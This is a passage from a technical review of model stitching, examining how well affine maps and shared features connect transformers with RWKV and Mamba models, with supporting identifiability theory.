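The shuffle control showed that the match is specific to each token, but it could still be fairly shallow. The residual stream starts as a vector that identifies the current token, and every block only adds to it. If both models still encode the token's identity at a given layer, an affine map can translate that part even if everything the models have inferred from the context is different. The shuffle would destroy this kind of match too, because it changes the token. Kotama and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated meaning from vocabulary, position and syntax.

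Their comparison of layers fits this concern. They fitted a linear map between every layer of RWKV and every layer of Pythia, for 1,024 pairs. R² averaged 0.87 for layers with the same number and 0.84 for all other pairs. The same-numbered Pythia layer was the best match for only three of RWKV's 32 layers. They scored the maps on the same vectors used to fit them, which inflates every value but doesn't explain why differently numbered layers match almost as well as same-numbered ones. Information that persists through the whole network, such as which token is present, would explain it.

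Same-numbered layers were also little more similar than other pairs when measured by CKA, with an average similarity of 0.05 compared with 0.03. For 26 of the 32 RWKV layers, the most similar Pythia layer was either the first or the last. Pairing layers by number was therefore a convenient choice, and other pairings might work as well or better. Between transformers, layers do seem to correspond roughly in order of depth, but *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer matches a band of neighbouring layers instead of a single one.

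A simple control would measure how much of the match comes from token identity. It would replace the converted vector with the average RWKV vector for the current token, regardless of context, and then run the rest of RWKV. If accuracy stayed the same, the stitch would have carried only the identity of each token.

### How much work each half does

Without that control, the best indication comes from an "early exit", in which Kotama and colleagues ran only the first blocks of Pythia and sent the result straight to Pythia's output layer. They compared the early-exit scores with the adapter's. The table shows them next to the scores for the affine stitch from Pythia into RWKV, again with ARC-Easy first and SciQ second.

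| Pythia blocks run | Early exit | Affine stitch into RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.8 / 30.5 | 60.2 / 69.6 |
| 9 | 29.7 / 33.0 | 56.0 / 68.0 |
| 17 | 40.6 / 50.1 | 57.5 / 69.6 |
| 25 | 57.5 / 69.4 | 59.2 / 68.2 |

After five blocks, Pythia is barely above chance by itself, so RWKV's 27 blocks must account for nearly all of the joined model's performance. The result is impressive but is weaker evidence of shared features, because RWKV might need little information from Pythia beyond the tokens themselves. After 25 blocks, Pythia has nearly finished, and the last seven blocks of RWKV hardly change the score.

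The cut at layer 16 is the most informative. Pythia's first 17 blocks alone can't answer most ARC-Easy questions, and only 15 RWKV blocks follow them. If the stitch passed on only the tokens, those 15 blocks would have to do the processing that RWKV spreads over 32, even though they normally receive vectors that already encode context. The joined model scores 57.5% on ARC-Easy, which suggests that RWKV uses some of the contextual information that Pythia computed.

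However, the early exit probably makes Pythia's first half look weaker than it is, because Pythia's output layer normally receives vectors from the last block. Fitting an affine map from Pythia's layer 16 to its last layer would give a fairer comparison.

### Ordinary text

Perplexity is a stricter test than multiple-choice questions, which only require the model to rank a few options. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexity on Alpaca and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for texts of 512 tokens and cuts at layer 4.

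| Network | Alpaca | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone | 3.42 | 11.33 |
| Pythia alone | 5.19 | 16.22 |
| Pythia into RWKV, affine | 3.86 | 21.73 |
| Pythia into RWKV, adapter | 3.85 | 45.00 |
| RWKV into Pythia, adapter | 6.40 | 93.87 |

On Alpaca, the affine stitch from Pythia into RWKV scores close to RWKV alone and better than Pythia alone. Scores on Alpaca may be low partly because the models' instruction training included similar text.

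On WikiText the affine stitch has less than half the adapter's perplexity, but the comparison favours the affine map because Kotama and colleagues refitted it on about 40,000 tokens of WikiText, while the adapter was trained only on Alpaca. Still, the result shows that a single matrix can do much better than the adapter's score suggests, and that part of the adapter's failure comes from its narrow training data. With texts of 2,048 tokens, perplexity improves to 15.74 for the affine stitch and 34.78 for the adapter, compared with 8.27 for RWKV alone, so the join doesn't fail at longer contexts.

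Refitting didn't help when stitching from RWKV into Pythia. At every cut and text length, the affine stitch did no better on WikiText than the adapter, so its perplexity at layer 4 was at least 93.87. The weakness of this direction is therefore not specific to the science questions or to maps fitted on Alpaca.

Kotama and colleagues also looked at a few answers from models joined by the adapter at layer 4. In both directions, the joined models named Paris as the capital of France and listed the primary colours. Both answered "hydrogen" when asked what water is made of besides hydrogen, but so did RWKV on its own. The join from Pythia into RWKV gave a circular description of a black hole, as a star that collapses "into a black hole".

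### Compared with stitches between transformers

Kotama and colleagues did not join two models of the same family, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from crossing between families. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide a rough reference in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted affine maps between smaller and larger transformers of the same series, kept both models frozen and measured next-token loss on web text.

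They used direct matching, but trained the maps in both directions together and penalised any difference between a vector and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. They chose the larger model's layer by its correlation with the smaller model's layer instead of by its number.

In the table, the RWKV–Pythia rows convert the WikiText perplexities above into losses by taking logarithms.

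| Front model → back model | Back model alone | Joined | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M → Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-6.9B → RWKV-7B | 2.43 | 3.08 | 0.65 |
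| RWKV-7B → Pythia-6.9B | 2.79 | 4.54 or more | 1.75 or more |

The stitch from Pythia into RWKV falls within the range for pairs of transformers, but the stitch from RWKV into Pythia is far outside it. From Pythia into RWKV, changing the architecture family seems to degrade the result no more than changing the size of a transformer.

This comparison is very loose. The texts differ, and the stitch from Pythia into RWKV was cut after five of 32 blocks, whereas Chen and colleagues cut in the middle of the network or about three quarters of the way through. They also used up to about 92 million tokens for their GPT-2 and Pythia maps, while the maps between RWKV and Pythia used about 40,000. More data might narrow the gap in the direction that worked poorly.

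The Gemma results show that how well a stitch works can depend heavily on its direction, even when both models are transformers. Chen and colleagues found that the weaker model, usually the smaller one, limits the joined network in either direction. This can't be the whole explanation for RWKV and Pythia, because RWKV predicts WikiText better than Pythia and the stitch works badly when RWKV comes first.

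It is also puzzling that the stitch from Pythia into RWKV works when Zhang and Xin's stitch between two Pythia models failed. Kotama and colleagues point out that they restore the mean and scale of every dimension after the conversion, while Zhang and Xin corrected only the overall length of the vector. If a few dimensions of the back model normally have very large values, correcting the length alone would leave those dimensions wrong. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

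### Manticore: joining a transformer to Mamba by training everything

Another system, Manticore, combines transformers with Mamba instead of RWKV. Roberts, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Hybrids with MAD Skills*, run blocks of both models side by side and add up their outputs with learned weights. Linear layers convert the vectors on the way into and out of each model's blocks. For two models of equal width, each of these converters computes

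(1 − α) W x + α x

where α is also the weight that the model's output gets in the sum. If one model has all the weight, the converter becomes the identity and the hybrid runs that model's blocks unchanged.

Roberts and colleagues gave the hybrid a new embedding layer and a new output layer. They first trained the converters on a billion tokens of web text with the original blocks frozen, then fine-tuned the whole hybrid on each task. A hybrid of Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M had a test loss of 2.18 on Alpaca, compared with 2.30 for Mamba and 2.50 for Pythia. On ELI5, a set of long answers to questions, the hybrid was only slightly better than Mamba (3.933 against 3.941), and on Penn Treebank, a collection of older English text, it was slightly worse (0.860 against 0.840).

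These scores provide little evidence about whether the models' activations match. The fine-tuning is one reason. Another is that in these tests all of Pythia's blocks ran in one branch and all of Mamba's in the other, and the hybrid mixed their outputs only at the end, so neither model's blocks processed vectors computed by the other.

In a smaller experiment, Roberts and colleagues mixed the two families by splitting GPT-Neo-125M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M into halves and feeding the second half of each a blend of both first halves' outputs. The best blends did better than either model alone, and much better than running the first half of one model and then the second half of the other. But in those pure combinations all the weight goes to one model at a time, which turns the converters into identity maps. The second model therefore received vectors that hadn't been converted to its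 own coordinates, so the poor result isn't evidence against affine stitching. Linear fits between frozen Mamba and transformer activations give more direct evidence about this pair of architectures.

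## How closely do Mamba's representations match those of transformers?

At the final layer, a linear map can usually convert a transformer's summary of a short text into something close to Mamba's summary of the same text. The match is looser in the middle layers, where a stitch would normally go. Nobody seems to have tested whether Mamba could continue computing from a transformer's converted activations, or the reverse. Researchers have instead run the models separately on the same text and compared the vectors. This is weaker evidence than NinaXander's experiments, which joined RWKV and Pythia into working models.

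### Five models reading the same texts

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers from different organisations: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. They wrote 200 short texts, 20 in each of ten categories such as facts, questions and grammatical nonsense, and later wrote a second set of 200 to check the results. In every model, the representations of code and non-English text were far from those of the other texts, so most of the tests used only the remaining 160 texts in each set.

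For each text, they averaged the vectors of all its tokens. If an affine map converts every token's vector correctly, it also converts the average correctly, because the average of M h_t + b is M times the average of h_t, plus b. But a map can convert the averages correctly and still get individual tokens wrong, and a stitch has to convert individual tokens.

In their first test, they found, for each text, the other text whose vector points in the most similar direction, and checked whether it was the same text in both models. This requires no fitted map. Two unrelated models would agree by chance on one text in 159, or 0.6%.

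The second test fits a linear map from model A's vectors to model B's, using least squares on 128 texts. It then applies the map to model A's vector for a new text and finds the most similar of 32 vectors from model B. The match is correct if both vectors come from the same text, so random guessing would be right 3.1% of the time. The table gives the results at the final layer, including those for a version of the second test that restricts the map to rotations.

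| Test | Chance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nearest neighbour, two transformers | 0.6% | 38.8% | 47.4% |
| Same nearest neighbour, Mamba and a transformer | 0.6% | 23.0% | 30.6% |
| Right text found through a linear map, all pairs | 3.1% | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Right text found through rotations, all pairs | 3.1% | 90.7% | 92.8% |

The four pairs that include Mamba had the lowest neighbour agreement in both sets. Even the weakest of these, Mamba and OLMo, agreed 22% to 27% of the time, which is 35 to 43 times as often as chance. The categories can't explain this much agreement, because two models that put each text nearest to a random member of its own category would agree only one time in 19, or 5%.

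With linear maps, Mamba no longer stood out as different from the other models. The 20 maps, one for each ordered pair of models, found the right text between 70% and 97% of the time, and the best map was between Mamba and SmolLM2.

### Different neighbours, same linear structure

Low neighbour agreement is compatible with a good linear map because, as with the vision models, stretching a space can change which points are closest. Suppose models A and B each have two activations per text, and B's second activation is always three times A's:

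| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Q | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| R | (1, 4) | (1, 12) |

In A, the cosine between P and Q is 0.89 and the cosine between P and R is 0.86, so P's nearest neighbour is Q. In B, the cosines are 0.89 and 0.97, so P's nearest neighbour is R. Although the stretch changes P's nearest neighbour, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 3 still converts every text's vector in A exactly into its vector in B.

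Gabriel and colleagues suggest that Mamba's activations are rotated or scaled differently from the transformers'. Rotation can't explain the low neighbour agreement, because it leaves all angles unchanged. Uneven stretching could, and so could a shift of the whole space, because the average vector was not subtracted before the neighbour test.

Their second kind of map allows only rotations and reflections. They subtracted each model's average, kept the top 100 principal components, and rotated all five models into a common space:

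z_m = R_m V_m (h_m − μ_m)

Here V_m selects the components of model m, and R_m is that model's rotation. The fitting alternates between rotating each model to match the average of all five as closely as possible and recomputing that average.

Accuracy at finding the right text ranged from 77% to 99% across the 20 ordered pairs of models. The two lowest scores were for Qwen to Mamba and Mamba to Qwen.

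Unrestricted linear maps include all rotations, yet they did worse than rotations, probably because they overfit. A map between two models of width 2,048 has about 4.2 million entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the 128 texts perfectly, and most of them convert new texts badly. A ridge penalty or more text might have closed the gap, so the result doesn't show that the spaces differ only by a rotation.

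Picking the right text out of 32 is also much easier than predicting its vector. The converted vector only has to be closer to the right text's vector than to the other 31, which is possible even with a low R². Gabriel and colleagues don't report R².

### Depth, vocabulary and mathematical notation

In the middle half of the networks, accuracy fell to 56–67% with linear maps and 26–40% with rotations. These averages cover all 20 ordered pairs, 12 of which are between two transformers, so the drop isn't specific to Mamba.

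At 75% depth, Mamba differed from the transformers hardly more than they differed from each other. Neighbour agreement was only 1.4 points lower for the Mamba pairs than for the transformer pairs in one set and 0.4 points lower in the other, compared with 16 and 17 points at the final layer. Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo rearrange their representations of the texts considerably on entering the last layer, and in partly the same way, while Mamba's change little. Gabriel and colleagues don't know why. This is mildly encouraging for stitching, because it suggests that a cut before the last layer would avoid most of the difference between Mamba and the transformers.

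Some of the match probably comes from shared vocabulary. At the embedding layer, before any model has taken context into account, rotations matched texts correctly 99% of the time. The words alone are enough to tell these texts apart, and some of that information may remain in the final layer. Gabriel and colleagues checked that text length and word rarity don't explain the agreement, but they didn't include an untrained network, which would show how much agreement shared words alone can produce.

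They also tested the common space on kinds of text that weren't used to fit it, choosing from ten texts, so chance was 10%. Accuracy was 90% for commands and for lists, but only 30% for mathematical expressions. Numbers weren't the main problem, since accuracy was 81% for ordinary prose full of numbers and 24% for text dense with symbols.

The models may still represent mathematics similarly. Code and non-English text also did badly at first, but adding them to the fitting data raised accuracy on them from 45% to 84% and lowered it on the other categories by only two points. Nobody repeated this with mathematical notation. There were only ten examples of each kind, all written by the researchers, so even the line between the kinds that worked and the kinds that failed is uncertain. Naturally occurring text would also be a better test, because one group's writing style could make the models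 look more alike than they are.

### Matching one feature at a time

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M to find which individual features transformers and Mamba models share. Both models have vectors of length 768 and use the same tokenizer, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so they first trained sparse autoencoders on each layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

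f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i)

x ≈ Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + constant

The training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large values of f, so most features are zero for any given token. Each layer has 24,576 features, and many represent something recognisable, such as the phrase "more or less".

They then ran both models on a million tokens. For every Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose values had the highest correlation with it. Since the best of so many candidates will always correlate somewhat, they also needed comparisons:

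| What they matched with Pythia's features | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Random features that are equally sparse | below 0.2 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.681 |
| Features of another Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
| Features of the same Pythia, from a second set of autoencoders | 0.806 |

The last row is roughly the best score that the method allows. Retraining the model with a different random seed lowered the score by 0.081, and switching to the Mamba architecture lowered it by another 0.044, about half as much. Mamba's score may be slightly inflated, because its 24 layers provide twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12. With models of 2.8 billion weights, the average scores were 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for another Pythia.

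More than 55% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the two matched features seemed to be about the same thing, because they responded most strongly to different examples. As with the RWKV–Pythia stitch, much of what the models share may therefore be the identity of the current token. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so their lower scores don't indicate a difference between families. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature unique to one of the two architectures.

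Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually had its match near Mamba's layer 10. This would help in choosing where to cut the two models for stitching.

The results for RWKV suggest that recurrent models should not be treated as one group. Mamba was no closer to RWKV-169M, another recurrent model, than to Pythia, a transformer. Its features had an average best match of 0.71 in RWKV-169M and 0.74 in Pythia.

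Shared features don't guarantee a good linear map, however. A matrix that acts on vectors of length 768 is completely determined by where it sends 768 independent directions. Each layer has 24,576 feature directions, so the matrix can map the other 23,808 to their counterparts only if the features are arranged in the same way relative to each other in both models. Correlations between single features don't measure that arrangement.

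Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) later made a much stronger claim on weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, they report that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature of Pythia-70M. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. A perfect match would score 1, but the highest score was 0.41. After seeing the range of scores, they counted any pair above 0.35 as aligned. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 on average. Without a random baseline, the 99.98% is very weak evidence that the two models' features match.

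### A circuit that runs one token late

Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba completes a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, a language model should predict "Potter". In transformers, one attention head records at the position of "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a second head finds that position and copies "Potter".

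Mamba does something similar without attention heads. Each layer applies a short convolution over the last few tokens before updating its recurrent state. In layer 17, this convolution combines "Harry" and "Potter", and the layer writes the pair into its state. When "Harry" appears again, the model reads "Potter" from that state. Wang and colleagues established this by replacing parts of the computation with values from a text without the repetition and measuring which replacements disrupted the prediction.

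Oddly, Mamba writes the pair into the state at the token after "Potter", one position later than necessary. The researchers saw the same delay in a preliminary study of another task and have no explanation for it.

The delay is in Mamba's recurrent state, which a stitch doesn't transfer. If the cut comes before layer 17, Mamba's convolution can still build the pair from the converted vectors. But if other information arrives one position late in the residual stream, an affine stitch can't correct the delay, because the stitch converts each position separately.

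### Spread-out variance and one dominant direction

Gabriel and colleagues found that two principal components accounted for between 98% and 99.8% of the variance across texts in the transformers' middle layers, but 10% to 20% in Mamba's.

Using about 500,000 token vectors from web text, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* that the representations of the transformers Pythia and Falcon had a single dominant direction, while those of Mamba and FalconMamba spread their variance much more evenly. Attention seems to be responsible for the dominant direction. In Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, that direction's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell again over the Mamba layers that followed.

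Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained linear classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the vectors of transformers and Mamba models. The classifiers needed a similar number of dimensions in both families, and removing the directions with the most variance hurt them about equally. One direction accounts for much of the variance in transformers, but it doesn't hold extra factual information.

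They fitted no map between the models, but the difference in variance has clear consequences for anyone who does. R² for a whole vector is a weighted average over the target's principal components:

R² = Σ_k v_k R²_k

where v_k is the share of the variance in component k. Suppose that a transformer has 90% of its variance in one direction. A map that predicts this direction perfectly and nothing else has an R² of 0.9, although it has lost almost everything the model knows. A map that misses only this direction has an R² of 0.1. If Mamba had 100 components with equal variance, a map into Mamba would have to predict 90 of them to reach 0.9. A high R² is therefore more impressive when Mamba is the target, and comparing the two directions by R² alone can be misleading.

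Rescaling every target component to the same variance would make the comparison fairer, but it would also give components that are mostly noise the same weight as useful ones.

How the front model's variance is spread across its components also affects the fit. In ridge regression, the penalty multiplies each component's contribution by s / (s + λ), where s is that component's sum of squares. With 100 components, an average s of 10 and λ = 1, every contribution shrinks by 9% if the variance is evenly spread. If one component has s = 901 and the others have s = 1, the large one hardly shrinks, but the other 99 shrink by half. A penalty that is harmless with Mamba in front could therefore remove much of the useful signal from a transformer. Using a much smaller λ avoids this but requires more data.

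A more basic problem with rotations is that they can't change how the variance is distributed. An unrestricted matrix can turn a long, thin cloud of points into a round one, but a rotation can't.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also measured similarity with CKA, which was 0.78 for sentences about a single kind of fact and 0.52 for general text. The gap remained when they adjusted for the difference in variance. An affine map may therefore work better when fitted to a narrow subject than to general text. After about 4% of its training, Pythia already resembled the finished Mamba roughly as much as it ever would.

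These results all concern the residual stream, and Mamba's recurrent state looks quite different. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found that Mamba-130M's state pointed in nearly the same direction for sentences about cats, quantum mechanics and the stock market, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. An affine map's offset could absorb the shared part, but the map would have to rely on the tiny differences that remain.

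### Carrying a concept from a transformer into Mamba

Besides converting whole vectors, a map can be used to transfer individual directions that correspond to concepts. A probe is a direction w that detects a concept, and the larger w · h is, the more likely the concept is present. A steering vector is a direction that pushes the model's behaviour towards a concept when added to the activations. Chen and colleagues used their affine maps to transfer both between transformers of different sizes.

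The two need different maps. A steering vector δ from model A becomes M δ in model B, where M is the map from A to B. A probe has to score B's vectors, so the experimenter converts those back into A's coordinates with a reverse map N:

w · (N h_B + b) = (Nᵀ w) · h_B + constant

The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀ w.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this on three transformers from different developers, using affine maps fitted on neutral text to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The maps' R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on texts about the two concepts. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors transferred less reliably, keeping 44% to 93% of their effect. A map with a poor R² can therefore still transfer a particular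 concept well.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a probe to detect harmful requests in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and used a rotation to transfer it to Falcon-Mamba-7B. They tested it on held-out categories of request. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.95 over eight categories, the same as for a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. On the hardest category, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. A probe transferred from another transformer, Mistral-7B, also averaged 0.95.

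Fitting the rotation on mismatched pairs, with a different request for each model, lowered the score to 0.33, which is below chance. The success with matched pairs therefore depends on a real correspondence between the two models' responses. The transferred direction also influenced whether Falcon-Mamba refused requests, far more than a random direction did.

This is the best evidence so far that a transformer and a state-space model share a linear direction for the same concept, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of their representation spaces match. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their maps on harmful and harmless requests, so the contrast between the two probably dominated the fit, whereas Sadeghi and Becker tested their maps on concepts that weren't used to fit them. Repeating the Mamba experiment with a map fitted on neutral text would be a stricter test.

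No comparable test seems to exist for language models built on long convolutions, such as Hyena, which mix tokens with filters as long as the text.

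## Why might networks of different design be linearly related at all?

A matrix can often convert one network's activations into another's, although nothing in the design of transformers, convolutional networks or state-space models guarantees this. There are three main explanations. The training objective may leave a network little freedom in how it arranges its final features. Any network that learns the patterns in the data may end up with the same geometry. Residual connections may lead networks to store information in a form that linear layers can read. All three could be true at once, but they have different implications for where a stitch should work.

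| Explanation | Where a stitch should work | What should make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | At the final features | Different outputs, or different probabilities for the same outputs |
| Statistics of the data | At any depth, for features that reflect common patterns | Different patterns in the training data |
| Residual addition | At any depth, if both networks also store the same features | A network without residual connections |

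### Equal probabilities give linearly related features

The argument from the training objective rests on a theorem about linear identifiability, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved for models that compute probabilities in this way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the vector of final features for input x, and g(y) is the output vector for token or class y, which is one row of the last layer's matrix. Most language models and image classifiers have this form.

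Suppose that models A and B give the same probabilities for every input. Take any two tokens, y and y₀, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum in the denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

(g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)) · f_A(x) = (g_B(y) − g_B(y₀)) · f_B(x)

Equal probabilities therefore mean equal differences between scores. If the features have d dimensions, repeat this for d different tokens y and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two matrices, D_A and D_B:

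D_A f_A(x) = D_B f_B(x)

If the rows of D_B are independent, D_B has an inverse, and

f_B(x) = D_B⁻¹ D_A f_A(x) = M f_A(x)

M depends only on the output vectors, so the same matrix works for every input.

For example, let both models have two features and three tokens: cat, dog and bird. Subtracting the output vector for cat from those for dog and bird gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in B. If A's features are (4, 3), dog scores 4 points more than cat, and bird scores 3 more. B's features must then be (2, 1), because no other pair of numbers gives the same two differences. The matrix M has the rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1).

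The proof doesn't depend on how either network computes f(x). Roeder and colleagues list transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, as examples, and the argument applies equally to Mamba or RWKV. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the two networks can differ in architecture and number of layers. The theorem doesn't require matching architectures, although *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes the guarantee as limited to that case.

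It requires the two models to have the same possible outputs, which for language models means the same vocabulary. It also requires varied outputs, with at least d + 1 tokens or classes for d features. Language models easily meet this condition. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 features. Most of the ImageNet networks in the earlier sections don't meet it, because 1,000 classes provide at most 999 independent differences and these networks have more features than that. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048.

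This is nearly the reverse of the condition for the empty stitch C_B⁺C_A, which exists when a classifier has at least as many features as classes. The ImageNet networks that allow an empty stitch are therefore the ones for which the identifiability theorem gives no full guarantee.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the outputs are less varied or the models differ in width, equal probabilities imply a linear relation only between the parts of the features that affect the output. In ResNet-50, at least 1,049 of the 2,048 dimensions lie outside that part, and the theorem allows them to differ between models in any way. If a map between image networks predicts variation in those dimensions too, the training objective alone can't explain it.

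Roeder and colleagues also checked how close real networks come to the ideal case. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer was much more linearly related across sizes than three earlier layers. In small networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10 images, the relation became more linear with more training, more data and greater width, as one would expect if better models approach the same probabilities. But the models in each test belonged to one family, so the experiments don't show whether models from two different families come equally close to the ideal case.

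### Nearly equal probabilities may not be enough

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that even a small difference in probabilities can cause a large departure from a linear relation. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, averaged with the first model's probabilities as weights. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal.

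A small version of their construction shows how this happens. Two language models with two final features have to predict which season a text names next, and the text always makes the answer clear. Each model places its features for the four answers a quarter turn apart on a circle. The output vector for each season points the same way as its features and has length ρ. Model A puts the seasons in calendar order, but model B swaps spring and summer:

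| Next word | Features in A | Features in B |
|---|---|---|
| winter | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| spring | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| summer | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| autumn | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

No affine map converts A's features into B's. Affine maps preserve midpoints, and in A, winter and summer have the same midpoint as spring and autumn. In B the two midpoints differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5).

When the right answer is winter, both models give it a score of ρ. Their scores differ only for the wrong answers. A gives spring a score of 0 and summer −ρ, and B does the reverse. With ρ = 3, each model gives the right answer a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. With ρ = 10, the probability is 99.99% and the divergence is below 0.0005. The two models have exactly the same training loss, but their features are just as far from a linear relation at ρ = 10 as at ρ = 3.

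In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of features are linear functions of each other, never rose above 0.001.

They saw something similar in ResNet-18 classifiers with only two final features, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. In one network, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The example is somewhat artificial, because ten classes squeezed into two dimensions have to fall in some order, whereas a normal ResNet-18 has 512 features. The networks' probabilities also differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example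 shows that equal performance isn't enough to make networks linearly related, but doesn't test whether nearly equal probabilities would be.

The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues identifies a kind of closeness that does guarantee a nearly linear relation. Their logit distance compares the models' scores directly, after each model's scores have been shifted to average 0:

distance² = average over x of ‖scores_A(x) − scores_B(x)‖²

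In the seasons example this distance is ρ√2, so it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 while the KL divergence shrinks. Disagreements about very unlikely answers count in full toward the distance but barely affect the KL divergence.

KL divergence limits the logit distance if every probability is at least some τ > 0, but the limit is very loose. The squared distance can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

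The difference also matters in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a larger one, and those trained to match its scores preserved its linear structure much better than those trained to minimise KL divergence.

Ordinary training minimises a loss that depends on the probability of the right answer, so it has little control over how a model ranks answers that are almost certainly wrong. The objective therefore explains only why two families *can* have linearly related final features. Real networks come close to this, so something else must lead them to similar arrangements, such as putting the seasons in the same order. Greater width may help, since wider networks had more similar features in Nielsen and colleagues' synthetic experiments.

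### How patterns in text can fix the arrangement

One candidate is the statistics of the training data. The simplest case is a word-embedding model, which gives each word a single vector based on which words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a matrix whose entries are approximately

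log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

where P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear close together, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears at all. An entry is high if the two words appear together more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that such models learn the main eigenvectors of this matrix, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The corpus therefore determines the geometry.

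Suppose the entry for each pair of seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year: 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones.

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| spring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Apart from a pattern that is the same for all seasons, the two strongest patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 3. Using them as coordinates puts winter opposite summer and spring opposite autumn, as in model A. Model B's order would require winter to appear with summer more often than with spring. Any two models that learn these statistics will therefore have the same arrangement up to a rotation or reflection, which a matrix can undo.

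Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance in time or space between what they refer to, the principal components of the word vectors are waves. Months then form a circle, because the calendar repeats. Historical years form an open curve with ripples, and slow waves have larger amplitudes than fast ones. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a large language model.

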